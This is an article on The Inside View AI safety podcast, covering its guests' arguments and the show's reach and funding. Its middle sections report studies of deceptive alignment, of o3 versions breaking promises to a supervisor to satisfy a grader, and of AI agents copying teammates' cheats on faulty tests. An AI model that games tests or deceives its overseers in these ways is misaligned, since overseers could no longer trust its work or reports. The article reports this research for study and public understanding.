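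The first developers of AGI would therefore have to use it for a "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building an unaligned one. Yudkowsky used burning all the world's GPUs (the chips used to train AI) to illustrate roughly how much power this would take, not as a recommendation. He thought no weaker act would work, because if modest abilities were enough, people could already do it themselves. The system would need to be capable of killing everyone, and its builders would need to have made sure that it didn't.

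Krakovna told Trazzi that planning for one dramatic move by a small group to stop others from deploying unaligned AGI seemed like "a very risky and bad idea". The plan assumes that there is no other way to stop them, which she traced to MIRI's pessimism about coordination. She was more hopeful, especially about cooperation between Western AI companies. She expected global cooperation to be harder, but was not sure it would be necessary. She wanted people to keep doing things that improve the odds, including alignment research.

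Many of her colleagues agreed. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team rated each item on Yudkowsky's list, and they disagreed with the need for a pivotal act more than with most other items. They accepted that somebody has to end the period of acute danger, but thought people could do this gradually. One respondent expected most of the world to oppose building an AGI to perform a pivotal act, and suggested it would be better to use AGI to explain the risks or improve regulation.

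The respondents were much less sure that cooperation would work. Three of the four comments on whether the world could agree not to build AGI began with "Unclear". About a year later, Krakovna was somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, because more people had come to accept the risks. The respondents also tended to agree with Yudkowsky that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over.

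### Hubinger's maze and Evans's function

Other guests worked on parts of the problem that researchers can test. In his 2021 interview, Evan Hubinger separated outer alignment, choosing the right training objective, from inner alignment, getting a model that pursues it. He imagined training an agent to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then putting it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost. It would be more worrying if the agent navigated the maze expertly but went to the arrow, because it would be using its skill for the wrong goal.

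Hubinger reserved the term "inner alignment" for models that carry out their own search for the best way to achieve some goal. He did not think researchers could yet tell whether a network was doing this, but he hoped interpretability tools would eventually let them look inside and find out. He wanted to build these tools into training rather than use them to check a finished model, since training on behaviour alone might produce a model that only pretends to do the right thing.

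In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training because it expects this to help it pursue a different goal later. Trazzi's notes on Hubinger's second interview give politicians and job seekers as human examples. Hubinger's 2024 research showed that bad behaviour deliberately implanted in a model can survive standard safety training.

A deceptively aligned model would need situational awareness, which means knowing that it is a model and recognizing its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. In August 2024, Owain Evans discussed a dataset for measuring this. He also discussed *Connecting the Dots*, a paper about out-of-context reasoning, which is a model's ability to work things out from scattered training data.

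The example in the interview was the function 3x + 1. Suppose researchers train a model on many separate input–output pairs. One document shows that 2 gives 7 and another that 5 gives 16, but none contains the formula. The researchers then ask what the function is, without putting any of the pairs in the prompt. The trained model can state the rule, which it could not do if it had only memorised the pairs.

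This makes it harder to keep information from a model. Even if developers deleted every document that explains how they test their models, a model might still piece the procedure together from hints.

### Pleasing the grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used training documents in a similar way to find out whose preferences a model optimizes for. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. None had gone through safety training.

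A model that pursues a high score behaves just like one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell the two apart, the researchers made these goals conflict. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task.

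The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. This also helps with Krakovna's difficulty in telling gaming from a lack of ability, because the late version could clearly keep its promise.

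The researchers ran similar tests with harmless preferences about coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The increase was small or uncertain on some of the tasks, and the researchers do not know why. To check the method, they applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

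A model like this could pass an alignment test because it predicts that the test will reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe deceptive alignment as the extreme case of this.

### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents pick up specification gaming from each other. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, like a test that expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions forbade cheating, and the agent could report the fault instead.

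When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

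Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. One possible explanation is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. Another is that they learn from the record how to pass a test that no correct program can pass, which would explain why they also copy rejected cheats.

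Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater, and nothing was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in small teams where nobody had marked the cheat as accepted. With one cheater present, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

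The experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. This result may not hold in other settings, since another study found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

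## How many people did the interviews reach, and what did they add to public understanding?

Most of Trazzi's guests did research and explained it on the side, but explaining AI safety is Robert Miles's job. He left a PhD in 2011 to focus on communicating AI safety, according to Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*. He made videos for the YouTube channel Computerphile and then started his own channel. By March 2024, his channel had 145,000 subscribers and its most-viewed video had about 600,000 views, according to the notes to *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles* (2024).

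### Miles and Stampy

According to Trazzi's outline, the 2022 interview spent about 26 minutes on YouTube, 23 on a chatbot called Stampy, 33 on avoiding doom and 15 on formalising alignment. In the notes, Miles is described as "not that optimistic" about humanity's survival. Shapira later put Miles's estimate of the chance of doom between 10% and 90%, depending heavily on how people respond.

Formalising alignment means stating the problem precisely enough to check whether a proposed solution works. In an interview the year before, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), Miles had discussed one obstacle, the difficulty of writing down what people want as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score). For example, a cleaning robot that scores a point for every gram of dust it collects could get a very high score by repeatedly emptying its bag onto the floor and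 collecting the same dust again.

Stampy began as a chatbot in a Discord community Miles had set up, where volunteers used it to answer comments on his videos. They then started writing a public collection of questions and answers for everyone from sceptical newcomers to people looking for work in the field. Some people told them Stampy was not serious enough for serious readers, so they also built a plainer version. The collection became a website, AI Safety Info, which Miles was promoting by 2023. That year he also talked about building a conversational agent from a dataset on AI safety, according to the contents list of Machine Learning Street Talk's *There is a good chance this kills everyone*.

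### Plays, views and money

Trazzi's audience was much smaller than Miles's. In his funding appeal for 52 videos, Trazzi reported that most episodes got 500 to 1,000 plays, counting a download or more than a minute of listening as a play. He listed three popular exceptions:

| Guest | Audio plays | YouTube views |
|---|---|---|
| Joscha Bach | 3,000 | 35,000 |
| Robert Miles | 1,300 | 35,000 |
| Connor Leahy | 1,200 | 16,000 |

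In the Nanda episode, Trazzi stopped to explain that "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety. Nanda asked whether any listeners didn't know that, and Trazzi guessed that at least 10% or 20% of his YouTube viewers didn't. If he was right, most viewers already knew of the movement, so the show mainly reached people with at least a loose connection to the field.

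The show earned very little. Sixteen supporters gave a total of about $100 a month through Patreon. Trazzi asked for $40,000, including his salary and travel, to make the 52 videos, or about $770 each. He promised to make proportionally fewer if he raised less, and warned donors that he tended to underestimate how long a good video takes.

At the time of the appeal, he had published five explainers, with 1,000 to 5,000 views each. He added four more during his daily uploads in mid-2024. By that August he had reported on roughly half of the planned 52 videos. One later donor, Ryan Kidd, instead gave towards the minimum costs of the SB 1047 documentary, which were listed as $15,000.

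### Putting a price on a minute

Austin Chen of Manifund, the site that hosted this appeal, wanted better estimates of what such projects achieve. In September 2025, Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a single measure, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute per dollar. Marcus Abramovitch, who did most of the analysis, recommends grants for Manifund. The formula is:

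views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm ÷ cost

The first three terms give the total minutes that people spent watching. The others adjust for quality:

- **Qa** is the quality of the audience. A random person counts as 1, and somebody with more influence or at a turning point in their career counts for more. Normal values run from 0.1 to 100, but an audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
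- **Qf** is the fidelity of the message, compared with an average Miles video. If the evaluator would swap four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its Qf is 1/4.
- **Qm** is how well the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from −1 to 1. Someone who most wants viewers to change careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video about pausing 0.5.

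In an example with invented figures, a 60-minute interview gets 10,000 views and the average viewer watches 20% of it, which makes 120,000 viewer-minutes. A Qa of 5, a Qf of 0.5 and a Qm of 0.8 multiply to 2, so the interview is worth 240,000 quality-adjusted minutes, or 120 per dollar if it cost $2,000 to make. Another evaluator who rated the audience 10 instead of 5 would get 240 per dollar from the same viewing figures.

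Chen and Abramovitch estimated that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, they calculated that paying people the average global wage of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, excluding production costs. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse than well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes.

They put Miles at 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. His weight of 12, almost entirely due to his audience, raises this to about 380 weighted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch had asked around 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and essentially everyone thought of Miles first. A few said they worked in the field partly because of him. However, Abramovitch met most of the 50 at a co-working space and a social event in San Francisco, so their answers are weak evidence about the general public.

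Miles replied that the estimate was much too low. His channel's statistics showed 46 million minutes, and he estimated another 97 million for his Computerphile videos, which the study had left out. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants, and concluded that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. That factor is probably too high, because Chen and Abramovitch count unpaid work as a cost and Miles paid for his early videos himself, so the grants are only part of what his channel cost.

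### The dispute over The Inside View

The study gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a quality weight of 0.2, one sixtieth of Miles's. Trazzi commented that his second most watched video was an interview with Miles, so it was hard to see how his content could be 60 times worse. He later proposed a weight of 2.7, the product of 6 for the audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 1 for the message. The message score is hardly informative, since most people who choose their own guests and topics would rate their own message just as highly.

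Trazzi also objected to the viewing figures. Where the study had no better data, it assumed that people watch 33% of a video, but his most viewed podcasts averaged 12%. Using the lower figure reduces the estimated viewing time for his own interviews. The Miles interview had 35,000 views and lasts about 160 minutes, so at 12% people watched 19 minutes per view, or 670,000 minutes in total, compared with 1.8 million at 33%. The choice of quality weight changes the result even more, because those 670,000 minutes are worth 134,000 quality-adjusted minutes at a weight of 0.2 and 1.8 million at 2.7.

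The argument over Trazzi's TikTok clips was partly about the study's data. He said that its viewing figures were too low by a factor of ten, and that it should have counted four weeks of work at $2,000 a week instead of about three months. He calculated 389 minutes per dollar, compared with the study's 18. Abramovitch stood by the longer period because Trazzi had been making clips before the grant began. Trazzi then accepted a cost of $26,000 and got 160 minutes per dollar, as he writes in *All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*. That figure doesn't include the quality weights. The study's weight of 0.1 for TikTok would reduce it to 16, but Trazzi's own weight of 1 wouldn't change it.

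In the discussion, Nanda called the 0.2 audience score for YouTube "pretty unreasonable". He guessed that the channel was niche enough that many of its viewers were already interested in AI safety. That is a good reason to raise the score, but also a reason to doubt that the interviews did much for public understanding, since these viewers least needed an introduction.

### Watching and learning

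Even accurate viewing figures would not show whether anybody understood the videos. A commenter who makes interactive training videos raised this objection, noting that YouTube was built for advertisers, who need to know that people saw something, not that they learned it. The commenter asks workshop participants before and after how important the AI revolution is, and the share who compare it to the evolution of humans typically rises from about 10% to 40%. This measures changed opinions, although a person can come to think AI is more important without understanding it better.

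Trazzi preferred to count actions. A small channel called Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, a rate of at least 2.5%. Trazzi believed that an animated video with 1.4 million views had led to far fewer emails. He acknowledged that counting actions is also short-sighted, because a video might start someone on a career change that takes years. A two-hour interview about interpretability would do badly on this measure because it gives viewers no immediate action to take, such as sending an email.

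The remaining evidence about The Inside View is mostly praise, much of it from people connected to the show. Emil Wallner, who called it one of the best podcasts for the AI safety community, had been on it twice and supported it on Patreon. Three of the 15 Patreon supporters Trazzi thanked in the notes to one 2023 episode had been guests.

Cameron Holmes, also a supporter, described himself as an outsider and said the show had helped him understand the key concepts and the state of the field, beyond what he had learned from Miles. Kunvar Thaman, who donated $500, had listened to almost every episode from 2022 and 2023 and thought the show was especially good for people starting a career in AI safety. Chen gave a token amount at around the same time. He had not listened much, was worried about the low view counts, and wanted more testimonials like Holmes's.

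Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution, which did well in the study, ran Trazzi's interview with Owain Evans. This is perhaps better evidence, because Labenz had his own listeners to think about. All this suggests that The Inside View was useful to newcomers and specialists who were already looking for something like it, but very little suggests that it changed what the wider public understood.

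### What Nanda's papers leave out

People who were already interested could have read the papers or listened to another interview. Nanda had appeared on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, in February 2023, seven months before Trazzi's episode came out. Both interviews cover induction heads and the network that adds numbers on a circle, so anyone who had heard the first had little need for the second on those topics.

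Filan pressed Nanda on whether his work might do harm. If interpretability researchers publish how networks work, companies could use the findings to build more powerful AI. Nanda said this was "by far my strongest guess" for how he might be making the world worse. He mentioned S4, a network design meant to compete with transformers. The S4 paper compared the design with induction heads, and Nanda suspected that research on induction heads had helped to inspire it. His rule of thumb was to be very careful with findings about the most advanced models and more relaxed about small ones, but he admitted he was "pretty confused" about many of these questions.

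Filan then compared interpretability to scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Safety-minded researchers had done some of the early work on them, and the results mostly helped everyone train better models. Nanda weakly disagreed, saying that scaling laws help people forecast but give no information about whether a model is aligned. He also said the comparison was hard to judge fairly because he already knew what scaling laws had led to, but not yet what the key results of interpretability would be.

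Trazzi asked more about how Nanda came to do this work. In The Inside View's transcript, Nanda says he accepted the arguments about AI risk long before he wanted to work on it. He nearly went into finance after his maths degree, then realised that he had no good reason for avoiding alignment and had never checked what the work involved. He spent a year on internships at three organisations, but none of them felt right. He then accepted an offer to work at Anthropic with Chris Olah, who founded the field of mechanistic interpretability, though he says his reasoning "wasn't great" and that he badly underrated the opportunity.

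Nanda had also stopped trying to find the most important problem. He had told Filan that fun mattered a lot to him, and his interview with Trazzi showed how much. When Trazzi asked about scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors, Nanda said he couldn't imagine switching to it even if he became convinced it was twice as valuable as interpretability, because he was so much more productive doing work he enjoyed and was good at.

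The papers also leave out where the projects came from. Nanda chose the addition network because he had read about grokking and noticed that it happened in tiny models on clean mathematical tasks, which seemed ideal for reverse-engineering. The later work on shuffling five objects began at a party, where he described the puzzle and two people suggested that representation theory, a branch of mathematics, was involved. One of them later sent him a first draft of the algorithm.

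Some of Nanda's habits would be easy to copy. He invites people to watch him do research on a video call for a few hours, which stops him from procrastinating. He had published seven hours of these recordings and had 16 more that he hadn't got round to releasing. When Trazzi spoke to him, he was mentoring nine people and found that about two hours a week per project was enough. He also said a common mistake is to get a number from an experiment and decide it is big without checking what shuffled data or random guessing would give.

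### Krakovna's posts and her answers

Krakovna's interview, *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, The Sharp Left Turn*, adds less to what she had already written. According to its introduction, it was about three of her recent posts, and the conversation mostly works through them in order. Her post on the sharp left turn is a better source on that topic than the interview because it is worded more carefully.

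The interview is a better source for her own opinions, such as her objection to pivotal acts, than the post on Yudkowsky's list, which combines her team's answers. She made the comparison with Move 37 when Trazzi asked a question to test a specific step in the argument, and her answer gave critics a definite claim to dispute.

Trazzi wanted guests to speak this freely, but it made some of their numbers unreliable. He asked readers not to quote the probabilities from an episode with a guest called Peter, apparently the forecaster Peter Wildeford, because they were "armchair forecasting". When a reader found mistakes in the survey figures from Katja Grace's interview, he corrected them and recommended her organisation's written report for any quantitative analysis. Some transcripts also contain errors. Trazzi used AI to produce at least one of them and apologised for its "terrible typos", and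 Nanda's transcript at first gives the name of Anthropic, where he worked with Olah, as "Entropic".
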